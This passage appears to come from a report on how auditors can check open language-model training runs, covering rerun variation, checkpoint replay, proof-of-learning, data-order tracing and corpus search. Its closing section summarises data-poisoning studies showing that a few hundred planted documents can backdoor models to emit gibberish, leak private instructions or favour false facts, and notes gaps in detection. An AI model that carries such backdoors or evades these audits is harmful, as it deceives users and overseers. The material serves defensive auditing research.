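*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", based on work with models that were already trained. For training, however, Zhou and colleagues consider full determinism too costly, if not infeasible, in production systems. Open-1B supports both views, since it shows that exactly reproducible steps are possible at more than a billion parameters but can multiply the cost of training. The results with deterministic attention suggest a much smaller penalty for an auditor who can use the same type of hardware as the developer.

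Open-1B is the release best suited to an exact rerun, because Gensyn fixed the arithmetic, the random numbers and the data order, and published hashes to compare against. Repeating the full training run on one machine with eight H100s would take about 110 days at the speed Gensyn measured without hashing. But Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so an auditor should check how much of its code can be inspected before relying on it.

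The Marin team logged code versions, datasets and settings, and used software designed to give repeatable results on the same TPUs. An auditor might be able to repeat one segment of the run exactly if Google still rents out those chips.

Pythia and OLMo offer less, because Pythia's data order and the training state of the first OLMo models help an auditor follow the same recipe but do not fix the order of every addition. Donaghy and colleagues say that training is not fully reproducible for Pythia, OLMo, Marin or Apertus. That is fair by their standard, which requires identical results on different hardware, though Levanter's developers claim only that a run will repeat on the same hardware.

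An auditor cannot make a training run deterministic after it has finished. If EleutherAI's GPUs added numbers in whatever order their units finished, nobody recorded that order, and even EleutherAI could not recreate it with the original machines and software. The auditor then has to check whether the rerun differs from the original by more than runs with the same code and data normally differ from each other.

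## How far apart are two honest runs, and would tampering show?

The best public measure of how much honest runs differ comes from *PolyPythias*. It trained the five smallest Pythia models (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) nine more times each, with new seeds. Together with the originals, these 45 runs make ten at each size. Some of the authors had also worked on Pythia, so the new runs are not an outside check on the old ones.

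Every new run used Pythia's original settings, version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX and the standard Pile. The seed changed both the starting weights and the arrangement of the text. GPT-NeoX shuffles whole documents before packing them into passages, so a new seed changes the passages themselves as well as their order. A recipe might follow a court ruling in one run and computer code in another. Because the starting weights and the text arrangement changed together, it is impossible to tell from these runs how much each contributed to the differences between them.

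Reusing the original seed and data order may not bring an auditor's rerun much closer to the original. In Tang and colleagues' preference test, the rerun of Pythia-160M was no more like the original than models with different data orders were. An auditor can therefore reasonably judge a same-seed rerun by the spread between seeds, though this may allow slightly too much difference.

### Similar scores, different answers

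*PolyPythias* gave the models eight tests. On four of them (ARC Challenge, LogiQA, WinoGrande and WSC), models of every size did about as well as guessing, so those tests could not reveal much about how runs differ. The other four were ARC Easy and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage). On these, models of the same size usually finished with similar accuracy. The paper plots the scores but does not tabulate them. An auditor can calculate the exact spread from EleutherAI's published evaluation files.

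The researchers flagged a run as unusual if its final score on any of the four informative tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the 50 runs were flagged, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. In both, the loss spiked during training and accuracy dropped suddenly. No other run had such spikes.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size in the study failed. That is a high rate, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. None of the 40 smaller models had the problem, so an auditor who measured the variation between honest runs only on small models would have missed it.

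The two-standard-deviation rule can also miss unusual runs, because those runs count towards the average and standard deviation used to judge them. If three of ten models were equally bad and the other seven were identical, the bad ones would lie only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the rule would flag none of them. An auditor should therefore leave the suspect model out when calculating the normal range.

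In the two unusual runs, the weights showed signs of trouble long before the scores fell. The researchers summarised every checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the average and the spread of the weights, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while seeds 3 and 4 left one state early and later returned to a previous one. An auditor could apply this method to released checkpoints without retraining anything. It has helped find unstable training, but the researchers did not try it on tampered models, and a few thousand planted documents might barely change such broad statistics.

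Similar scores can also hide many different answers. The researchers measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here p₀ is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two models choose evenly among four options, pₑ is 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 means

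p₀ = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent.

On ARC Easy and SciQ, kappa between seed 0 (the original run) and the other seeds was about 0.5 from roughly step 10,000 to the end of training. On four-choice questions, where chance agreement is 25 per cent if neither model favours an option, two honest runs of the same recipe would therefore give different answers to about 375 questions in every 1,000. Chance agreement is higher if both models favour the same option. If it were 40 per cent, the same kappa would mean different answers to 300 questions in every 1,000.

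Such models can still have identical scores. Suppose each answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both are right on 400 of them. Each is then right alone on another 100, and both are wrong on the remaining 400. If they pick the same wrong answer on 225 of those, they agree on 625 questions in total, which gives a kappa of 0.5.

Agreement was higher early in training, with kappa near 0.7 around step 1,000. The researchers suspect that the models had not yet learned much and were all choosing the same wrong answers. High agreement therefore doesn't always mean that two models have learned the same things.

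Only the three larger sizes can be compared cleanly with seed 0, because the archived seed-0 results at 14 and 31 million parameters came from the mislabelled models, according to the unsigned note of August 2026.

### The OLMo twins

*PolyPythias* only covers models up to 410 million parameters, but Ai2 trained its first 7-billion-parameter OLMo twice to confirm that its code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia processors (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*). One run used up to 256 machines in the LUMI supercomputer, each with four AMD MI250X accelerators. The other used 27 machines with eight Nvidia A100s each.

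After 2 trillion tokens, the two models had "nearly identical performance" on Ai2's tests. But Groeneveld and colleagues do not give a separate score for each run. They report results for only one OLMo-7B checkpoint, taken 2.46 trillion tokens into training, which averaged 69.3 per cent on eight tests. An auditor cannot tell whether "nearly identical" means a difference of a tenth of a percentage point or a whole one, so the comparison is reassuring but too imprecise to judge other runs against.

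The runs processed the text in the same order, but they differed slightly in batch size as well as in hardware. The paper gives the batch as 2,048 passages in one place and 2,160 in another. These may be the settings for the two clusters, since 2,160 divides evenly among the Nvidia cluster's 216 processors and 2,048 does not. If so, the runs differed by about 5 per cent in the amount of text processed by any given step, and anyone comparing their checkpoints should match them by number of tokens processed.

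The starting weights probably differed as well. The training report *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* says that one run had a series of loss spikes that the other did not, and attributes them to a bad random initialization. The run with the spikes was probably the AMD run, because the settings in Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024) include file paths on LUMI, although the run's tag includes the name MosaicML, the company that provided the Nvidia machines.

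The team let the run continue because the loss recovered quickly each time, and the final model performed about as well as its twin. But the spikes in the two unusual Pythia runs came with a lasting drop in accuracy. A spike in a published log is therefore a reason to examine the run more closely, but it is not evidence of tampering and may not mean the model is worse.

### Comparing a suspect model with its reruns

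Suppose an auditor suspects that someone tampered with the released Pythia-410M and retrains the model for comparison. If the released model scores ten points lower than the retrained one on ARC Easy, something went wrong in one of the two runs. But most tampering would have a smaller effect, which the auditor has to distinguish from the variation between honest runs.

The number of reruns limits how well anyone can do this. If the released model is honest, it is just one more run of the same recipe. With n reruns there are n + 1 models, each equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the released model comes last is

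1 / (n + 1).

An honest model scores lower than a single rerun half the time. The auditor would need 19 reruns to reduce the chance of wrongly suspecting an honest model to 5 per cent. For Pythia-410M, those reruns would take a machine with eight H100 processors about 16 weeks.

The auditor can use fewer reruns by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. With five reruns, the auditor could then call the released model's score abnormal at the same 5 per cent level, counting differences in either direction, if it lay at least about three standard deviations from the reruns' average. More reruns lower this threshold, but never below about two standard deviations, because there is only one released model and its score partly reflects luck. If honest scores had a standard deviation of half a point, even unlimited reruns would not reliably expose tampering that lowered the score by less than a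 point. The two unusual runs at 410 million parameters also suggest that scores may not follow a bell curve.

A backdoor may not change the score, because ordinary test questions almost never contain the trigger. Bordt and Pawelczyk's backdoored model, for example, scored almost the same as Ai2's.

Comparing individual answers with a single rerun is not much better. If tampering changed ten answers in 1,000, they would be hard to distinguish from the 375 or so on which two honest runs differ.

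Several reruns allow a more sensitive test, in which the auditor looks for questions on which exactly one model disagrees with all the others. With nine reruns and the released model, an honest released model should be the one that disagrees on about a tenth of these questions, or about 20 out of 200. A count of 60 would suggest that the released model differs systematically from the reruns.

That difference could still have an innocent cause. The released model might have had an unstable run, like seeds 3 and 4, or the auditor's software might have lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, as happened in Paulo's accidental variation on Pythia-160M. The test also covers only the questions asked, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

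For the small Pythia models, an auditor could avoid most of the retraining by using the nine extra seeds in *PolyPythias* as the reruns. But this requires trusting some of the people who made the original models. The researchers published the tokenized text in the order used for each seed, so an auditor could first retrain one or two of the extra models and check that they behave like the published versions.

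### Looking for a behaviour that is already known

Retraining is much more informative when the auditor knows what to look for. Suppose a user discovers that a released model inserts a security hole into the code it writes on 90 of 100 requests containing a certain odd phrase, and on two of 100 requests without it. The auditor can retrain the model from the published data and code, then try the same 200 requests. The effect is so large that variation between honest runs is not much of an obstacle.

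If the retrained model responds to the phrase in the same way, the cause is probably in the published data or code. Two independent runs are very unlikely to develop the same strange response by accident, so even one rerun that shows it is strong evidence. The developer or an outsider may still have planted examples in the public text, so the auditor has a reason to search the data for the phrase.

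The same reasoning applies to less sinister behaviour. In *PolyPythias*, models of all five sizes were tested on completing simple sentences, and they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words such as "man" between training steps 100 and 1,000. Because this happened across sizes and seeds, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the training text. An auditor who found the same preference in one released Pythia model would have no reason to suspect a hidden change.

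If a released model shows a behaviour that several retrained models lack, the cause probably lies outside the published record. The developer may have trained on extra text or edited the weights after training. The record could also contain an honest mistake, such as the wrong dataset label on the two smallest Pythia models. At least some reruns should use the original seed and data order, if available, because the behaviour might depend on these published random choices. If every rerun changed them, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the record was incomplete.

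One rerun without the behaviour is not enough to show tampering, because some behaviours appear in only some honest runs. Suppose seed 4 were the only 410-million-parameter model released, and an auditor, puzzled by its poor accuracy, retrained it once with a new seed. The new model would probably be normal, since eight of the ten runs were. The auditor might then conclude that somebody had damaged the released model, when its training had just been unstable.

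A short calculation shows how much further reruns help. Suppose that a fraction p of honest runs develop a certain behaviour. The chance that the released model has it and n reruns all lack it is

p · (1 − p)ⁿ.

The auditor does not know p, but this chance is largest when p = 1 / (n + 1). The table gives this maximum.

| Reruns, all without the behaviour | Share of honest runs that best explains this | Largest chance of this result if the released model is honest |
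|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 7% |
| 10 | 9% | 4% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% |

Honest variation could produce the result up to one time in four with one rerun, but at most about one time in 25 with ten.

These figures apply only if the auditor chose the behaviour before testing the released model. In practice, somebody usually notices a strange behaviour first and the auditor investigates it afterwards. A model has an enormous number of possible quirks, and two honest runs disagree on many test questions. Every honest model therefore probably has some quirks that no rerun shares, and a thousand users looking for a month will find a few of them.

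The nature of the behaviour matters as much as the number of reruns. If a model names an unusual capital for one small country and ten reruns do not, the most likely explanation is chance. A security hole that appears only after a particular phrase is much harder to explain by chance, because it is specific, works reliably and would be useful to an attacker. If several reruns lacked it, that would be good evidence of an undisclosed change, although the auditor would still have to rule out mistakes in the record and the reruns.

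Behaviours that are a matter of degree need more reruns. On tests of gender bias, the *PolyPythias* models varied widely from seed to seed. The researchers attribute this more to the tests, some of which are short or have poorly written questions, than to real differences in bias. If a released model scored as more biased than a single rerun, the gap could come from the test as easily as from tampering. A longer test would reduce the noise, and more reruns would show how much variation remained.

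Rerunning training several times is practical only for small models. Five reruns of Pythia-410M would take one eight-H100 machine about a month, but five reruns of OLMo 2 7B would take it about 20 years. Existing reference models are also scarce at that size. The best set mentioned in *PolyPythias* consists of ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design. Madaan and colleagues trained them in 2024 with different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but the checkpoints were still not public when *PolyPythias* was written.

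## Can an auditor check a run without repeating all of it?

Checkpoints divide a training run into short stretches, so an auditor can repeat only a few of them. Each of Pythia's 143 intervals of 1,000 steps takes about 0.7 per cent of the run's computation. On one machine with eight H100 processors, one interval would take about an hour for Pythia-410M and a little over a day for Pythia-12B. Some other checks need no training, though they cover less.

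### Replaying one interval

To replay Pythia's training from step 72,000 to step 73,000, an auditor would:

1. load the weights from step 72,000 with the rest of the training state, including the optimizer values and the position in the learning-rate schedule;
2. feed the model the 1,000 batches that the developer recorded for those steps, in the same order;
3. compare the resulting weights with the published checkpoint for step 73,000.

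If the auditor's hardware and software reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, the two sets of weights should be identical. Otherwise rounding will separate them slightly, and the auditor has to decide how large a gap to accept. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the gap relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i)‖ / ½(‖Ŵ(i) − W(i−1)‖ + ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖).

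W(i−1) and W(i) are the published checkpoints at the start and end of the interval, Ŵ(i) is the set of weights the auditor gets by replaying it, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved 10 units in both runs and ended half a unit apart, the error is 5 per cent. The auditor can set the tolerance by replaying the same interval several times and measuring how far apart the results are.

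This works only if rounding differences have little time to grow. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured this growth in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When they repeated the whole training run with the same starting weights and data order, the final weights were almost as far from the original's as an unrelated model's would be (0.955 times the distance). When they repeated single steps, the largest gap was about 0.001 of that distance. Repeating intervals of about 390 steps kept the gap well below that of the full rerun. Language models may behave differently, but shorter intervals should keep the gap smaller for them too.

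Replaying all 143 Pythia intervals would be better evidence than one full rerun, for the same amount of computation. Each replay starts from published weights, so a rounding error in one cannot carry over into the next. Different groups could also replay different intervals at the same time.

### Which releases an auditor can replay

Missing optimizer values are the usual obstacle to rerunning a single interval of training. EleutherAI offers Pythia's final-step values, according to the README copy on Ecosyste.ms, but these don't help because no interval starts at the final step. An auditor would need the intermediate values mentioned in the unsigned note of August 2026, except for the first interval, where Adam's running averages start at zero.

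The first OLMo models have the training state needed for a replay, and so does OLMo 2 1B at the start of its last stage. Amber has no saved optimizer values, but when its training restarted, the optimizer's averages went back to zero. An auditor who knew where the restarts happened could replay the training that followed them, provided the checkpoints were not among the rounded ones.

In a replay experiment, Choi and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who trained on unreported extra text. They used the first, 72nd and 143rd training intervals of the deduplicated Pythia-70M, and the extra text equalled 1/32 of each interval's data. They then retrained each interval on the reported text alone. The dishonest developer's checkpoint was further from the retrained one than honest repeats were from each other.

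So replay can detect about 65 million extra tokens in an interval of 2.1 billion, at least in a small model. The experiment is weaker evidence that Pythia's own record is accurate. The paper leaves unclear where the optimizer values came from, and whether the honest case used EleutherAI's next checkpoint or one that the researchers had trained themselves. The original team's retraining with feminine pronouns does not confirm the record either, because Biderman and colleagues changed the text.

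### How many intervals to check

Suppose that somebody altered m of a run's N intervals, and an auditor replays n of them at random. The chance of picking at least one altered interval is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If only one of Pythia's 143 intervals was altered, this is simply n/143, so ten replays would find it 7 per cent of the time. The next table gives the chance for other cases.

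| Altered intervals | 10 replays (7% of the run) | 25 replays (17%) | 50 replays (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 17% | 35% |
| 5 | 31% | 62% | 89% |
| 15 | 68% | 95% | more than 99% |

These figures assume that a replay always exposes an altered interval, which is optimistic when the auditor has to allow for some difference between the replay and the original run. Random replays are still a good check on changes that run through much of the training, but for a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered interval, the auditor would have to replay 136 of the 143.

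The auditor can improve the odds by replaying some intervals in which the weights moved unusually far. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and added unreported text to one of the run's 18 intervals. Adding either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent of computer code made the weights move unusually far in that interval. An auditor needs only the checkpoints to calculate these distances for a whole run, and can do so before replaying any of it.

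If a dishonest developer spreads extra text over many intervals, a random replay is likely to catch some of it, while a lot of extra text in one interval may stand out. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount in a few intervals could escape both checks, and that may be enough for a backdoor.

The auditor should probably also replay more intervals from late in the run. Models reproduce recent text better than older text, as LLM360 found with Amber, so a behaviour planted late has less time to fade.

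### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues proposed replay as a way to settle who trained a model. If someone copies a model and claims to have trained it, the real developer can produce a record of the run, which the thief lacks. Jia and colleagues call this record a proof-of-learning. They also intended it for projects that hand parts of a training run to outside machines and need to check that each machine did its work.

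The record contains regular checkpoints, the batches used between them, the training settings and hashes of the training data. The developer encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and time-stamps it. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, because a thief could otherwise submit a record that starts from the stolen model. For ResNet-20, the test detected that the weights were no longer random after about seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing. An auditor could use the same test on Pythia's step-0 checkpoints to check that training did not start from an undisclosed model.

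The verifier then replays the largest weight changes in each pass through the data and accepts the record if every result falls within the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so a faked record is most likely to fail at the large ones. They argue that faking a record should take at least as much computation as training the model, because working backwards from the final weights to plausible earlier ones is no easier than training forwards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers later found ways to exploit the leeway in such checks to produce false proofs with little computation.

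Even a secure proof-of-learning would not solve the auditor's problem. It is meant to stop people from claiming credit for work they did not do, but a developer who plants a backdoor has usually done all the work. That developer could provide an accurate record of training on poisoned text, and every replay would succeed. Focusing on large changes could also miss the backdoor, because a small amount of planted text may not cause one.

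Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal for what they call proof-of-training-data, which should expose a false account of the training text even if the developer is willing to spend more than the original run cost. They say their checks catch every attack on proof-of-learning published by 2023, but they do not claim to have proved the checks secure.

### Did the model train on the published text?

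A model usually predicts a passage a little better just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues use the effect to check the developer's list of what the model processed in each interval. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where held-out text is similar text that the developer kept out of training. They then calculate how much this advantage rose over interval i:

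ΔM = M(d, W(i)) − M(d, W(i−1)).

The rise should be larger for passages from that interval than for training text in general. To test the claimed data order, the auditor samples passages from the interval and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for all the training text. If the claimed order is false, about half the sampled passages should be above the median. A count of 65 out of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a count that high only about twice in 1,000 tests.

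A related calculation gives a rough upper limit on how much of the listed text the developer skipped. The auditor finds the ΔM value below which a tenth of held-out passages fall, then checks what share of the interval's passages fall below it. If the model trained on none of the interval's passages, that share should be about 10 per cent. If the share is 2 per cent, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the text.

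Choi and colleagues tested these methods on their GPT-2 and on the deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The memory effect was stronger in larger models. It was still clear at the end of training in the 1-billion-parameter model but had become faint in the 70-million-parameter one, where the limit on skipped text was too loose to be useful.

The tests need only about 1 per cent of the training text. The auditor calculates losses for four samples of that size, and each calculation takes about a third as much work as training on the same text, so the total is

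4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

of the cost of the run. The researchers plot their results and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. In their GPT-2 simulations, the limit on skipped text distinguished honest intervals from those in which the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent. An auditor who wanted to rely on the method for another model would have to measure the error rates on runs known to be honest.

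The main weakness is that the auditor can test only passages the developer has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues added unreported text to a GPT-2 interval, a replay showed something unusual but the memory test did not. They say their methods cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. A good result is evidence that the model trained on the published text, but the model may have trained on other text as well.

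### Tracing a model by its data order

A finished model also keeps a faint trace of the whole data order, because it tends to give slightly higher probability to text from later in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this trace to test whether one model derives from another. Their statistic is

ρ = rank correlation of log p(x) with t,

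where p(x) is the probability that the suspect model gives to a training passage x, and t is the passage's position in the original run. The correlation is 1 if ranking the passages by probability puts them exactly in training order, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so the researchers usually subtract the log probability from an unrelated reference model first.

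The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but an auditor can detect them by using a very large number of passages. For an unrelated model, the standard deviation of ρ is about 1/√n with n passages. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero, which often happens by chance. With a million, it is ten standard deviations from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. If the developer shuffled the text, an unrelated model would show a correlation with the order of the passages only by chance, whatever the passages contain. The researchers can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the chance that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as strong.

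They tested 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. At that threshold, the test would miss about 15 per cent of these models and wrongly identify one unrelated model in 100 million as a derivative. Three of the misses were small Pythia derivatives that fine-tuning had badly damaged, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 against about 3 for the original.

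Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test for developers who suspect that a company is using their model without credit, but an auditor can also run it on an official release. They ran it on Pythia-2.8B-deduped and found that the model had probably trained on the standard Pile, contrary to its documentation (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). If they are right, this is the third Pythia model with mislabeled training data, after the 14- and 31-million-parameter ones. Researchers have often used Pythia-2.8B-deduped to study how training works.

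This check required no retraining and used at most a million passages of 64 tokens each, or about 0.02 per cent of the tokens in Pythia's training. It would also keep an auditor from making a false accusation if they replayed the model's training on the deduplicated text and got a mismatch, probably because of the wrong label.

The test can detect a model's origin even after fine-tuning, which is useful for tracing copies but a drawback for an auditor looking for tampering. If a developer finished an honest run and then fine-tuned a backdoor into the model, the final weights would still show the published data order. To detect that change, the auditor would have to compare the release with the last checkpoint or replay the final interval.

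Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their data private could disclose the training order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and let outsiders run the test on those. This could help trace copies of open-weight models, but it would provide little evidence about tampering because the developer would choose which documents to disclose.

### Refereed reruns

If two parties use software that gives identical results on different chips, they can settle a disagreement without any tolerance. *Verde* applies an older idea called refereed delegation, in which two parties run the same program and a referee with little computing power decides between them. If the hashes of their final weights match, the referee accepts the result. If not, the procedure is as follows:

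1. Each party sends the hashes of, for example, 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. The parties rerun the interval just before it with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single training step.
3. For that step, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
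4. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee recomputes that one operation and sees which party was wrong. If they disagree on the operation itself or its inputs, the referee can settle the matter from the agreed program and the earlier hashes.

A run as long as Pythia's would need four rounds of narrowing, since 20⁴ is 160,000 and the run has 143,000 steps. Each party would repeat

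1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … ≈ 5.3%

of its training. The referee's share is far smaller, because one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Storage is a larger burden. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 20 checkpoints of the weights alone take several hundred gigabytes.

The referee reaches the right result as long as at least one party is honest. If both parties made the same secret change, their hashes would match and the referee would have nothing to investigate. An auditor who acts as the second party has to repeat the full run, so the method saves work only for the referee. *Verde* was written mostly by researchers at Gensyn, which develops the software and has an interest in its success.

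The method cannot settle a dispute over Pythia. EleutherAI's processors did not add numbers in a fixed order, so the first disagreement would almost certainly be a rounding difference. Open-1B is much better suited to the method because Gensyn's software fixes that order. The version in *Verde* worked on only one processor at a time, but Gensyn trained Open-1B on several machines. An auditor with the same software could rerun the 100 steps between two Open-1B checkpoints and judge the result without allowing for rounding differences.

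### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, an auditor would not have to rerun anything. The developer's software produces a short file alongside the result, and anyone can use that file to check that the computation followed the agreed rules, usually in well under a second. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the data or the weights. Neither kind requires a second honest party.

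The difficulty is producing the proof. *Verde* estimates that this takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and cites a figure of about 15 minutes for one training step of a small network. At that speed, 143,000 steps would take about four years, and Pythia's steps are probably much larger. Gensyn has a reason to stress this overhead because it offers an alternative, but other work also suggests that the overhead is very high.

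*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes the task easier by proving only the training of a small set of added weights. Producing a proof still took 16.8 seconds for each step of 2,048 tokens, while checking the final proof for the whole run took less than 0.2 seconds. One Pythia step covers 1,024 times as many tokens. Even if ordinary pretraining took no longer per token to prove, which is unlikely, one such prover would need about 78 years for a complete Pythia run.

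By October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) had estimated how long it would take to train 14 model designs with a proof, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. But the researchers timed individual operations on made-up data and added up the times for each design, so nobody trained a 13-billion-parameter model with a proof. They also used one passage of 512 tokens at a time, whereas a Pythia training step uses 4,096 times as many tokens.

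Refereed reruns are much closer to practical use than cryptographic proofs. *Verde* estimates that they take less than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, including the second run, and Gensyn has already trained Open-1B with the underlying software. For a pretraining run of that size, an auditor can currently hope for reproducible arithmetic and published hashes, but not a cryptographic proof.

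### When the developer commits to the data

A data hash's usefulness to an auditor depends on when the developer published it. EleutherAI published its hash for the deduplicated training file after training, so the hash confirms only that a copy matches the published file. A dishonest developer could train on a file containing planted text, remove that text, and then publish the cleaned file with a correct hash.

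A hash published before training prevents this. The developer can keep the data private at first, but any file released later must match the hash. Jia and colleagues suggest time-stamping the signed record or placing it in a public ledger so that nobody can backdate it. The hash does not prove that the developer trained on the file, so the auditor also needs replays or memory tests.

Choi and colleagues go further and derive the seed from the data. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a number of its choice, and hashes the result:

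seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is the chosen number, which lets the developer try more than one seed. The seed fixes the starting weights and the data order. If the developer later deletes one planted sentence from the published data, the seed changes, and so does the entire data order. The auditor can calculate the new order from the published files, and a memory test should show that the checkpoints do not match it.

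This adds almost no work for the developer, but it has to happen before training begins, so it cannot be used to check existing models. Pythia's seed, for example, was 1234, the default in EleutherAI's software, and has no connection to the data. The method also does not suit reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, because the model generates much of the training text during training and the developer cannot hash that text in advance.

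Pythia does have an informal substitute. EleutherAI distributed the Pile before training the models, and other developers had already used the dataset by then. An auditor with one of those early copies could tokenize it and compare the result with the data that EleutherAI now publishes for the standard models. A match would show that nobody had cleaned up the published text after training, but it would not rule out harmful text that was in the Pile from the beginning.

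## Can an auditor find planted text in the published training data?

A training run that was reported accurately will pass every rerun, replay and memory test even if its data contains planted text. An auditor who doubts the published data therefore has to search it, and the chance of finding planted text depends mostly on what the auditor already knows.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Scanning a whole corpus (a collection of training text) for every query would be slow, so search tools build an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array. The software treats every position in the corpus as the start of a string that runs to the end, sorts these strings alphabetically, and stores the sorted list of positions. For the word "banana" the sorted strings are

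a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.

Strings with the same beginning are next to each other, so "an" begins the second and third entries. To count a phrase, the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 39 comparisons will find one entry among the Pile's 380 billion tokens (counted with a different vocabulary from Pythia's).

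The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for a position in the sorted list, or about 2.7 terabytes for the Pile. Indexing a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine without GPUs, and counting a phrase in it took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The team also put a search page online for the Pile, Dolma and two other collections. The search matches only identical series of tokens, so one changed word prevents a match, but a query can combine several phrases or spellings.

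*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this index to trace a model's answers to its training text. For the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B, it covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. Within each sentence of an answer, it finds the longest runs of whole words that appear verbatim in the training text. It keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, giving priority to those with rare tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average-length answer (458 tokens) took 4.46 seconds.

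OLMoTrace searches the training data only for text from the model's answer. A trigger is normally in the user's request, so an auditor should search for parts of the request separately. Liu and colleagues, who built the tool, warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

Small edits can also defeat word-for-word matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with another system, HST, on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than HST, on a scale where 100 per cent means the true source always ranked first. Each renamed variable broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared.

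An auditor can also profile a corpus as a whole. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) profiled ten corpora for general statistics, data quality and matters of social concern, and released its tools. Profiling can expose a widespread problem, but a few hundred planted documents would hardly change a statistic calculated over billions.

### How little planted text is enough

Several groups have poisoned their own training runs to measure how much text it takes. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used Ai2's OLMo code to train models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. Planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the data. In separate runs, they tried to make models do one of four things:

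- produce gibberish after a trigger;
- repeat their private instructions after a trigger;
- comply with harmful requests after a trigger;
- favour a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger.

They then turned the models into assistants with clean post-training. Every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests survived. The gibberish models produced gibberish in up to 100 per cent of their answers when given the trigger, and were otherwise indistinguishable from clean models. The gibberish backdoor survived even when planted text was only 0.001 per cent of the data, or about a million tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk later reproduced the gibberish and instruction-repeating backdoors in their OLMo 2 1B run.

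Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training text. Models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase when 250 documents were planted, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

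Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point, with planted text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of planted passages. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive post-training.

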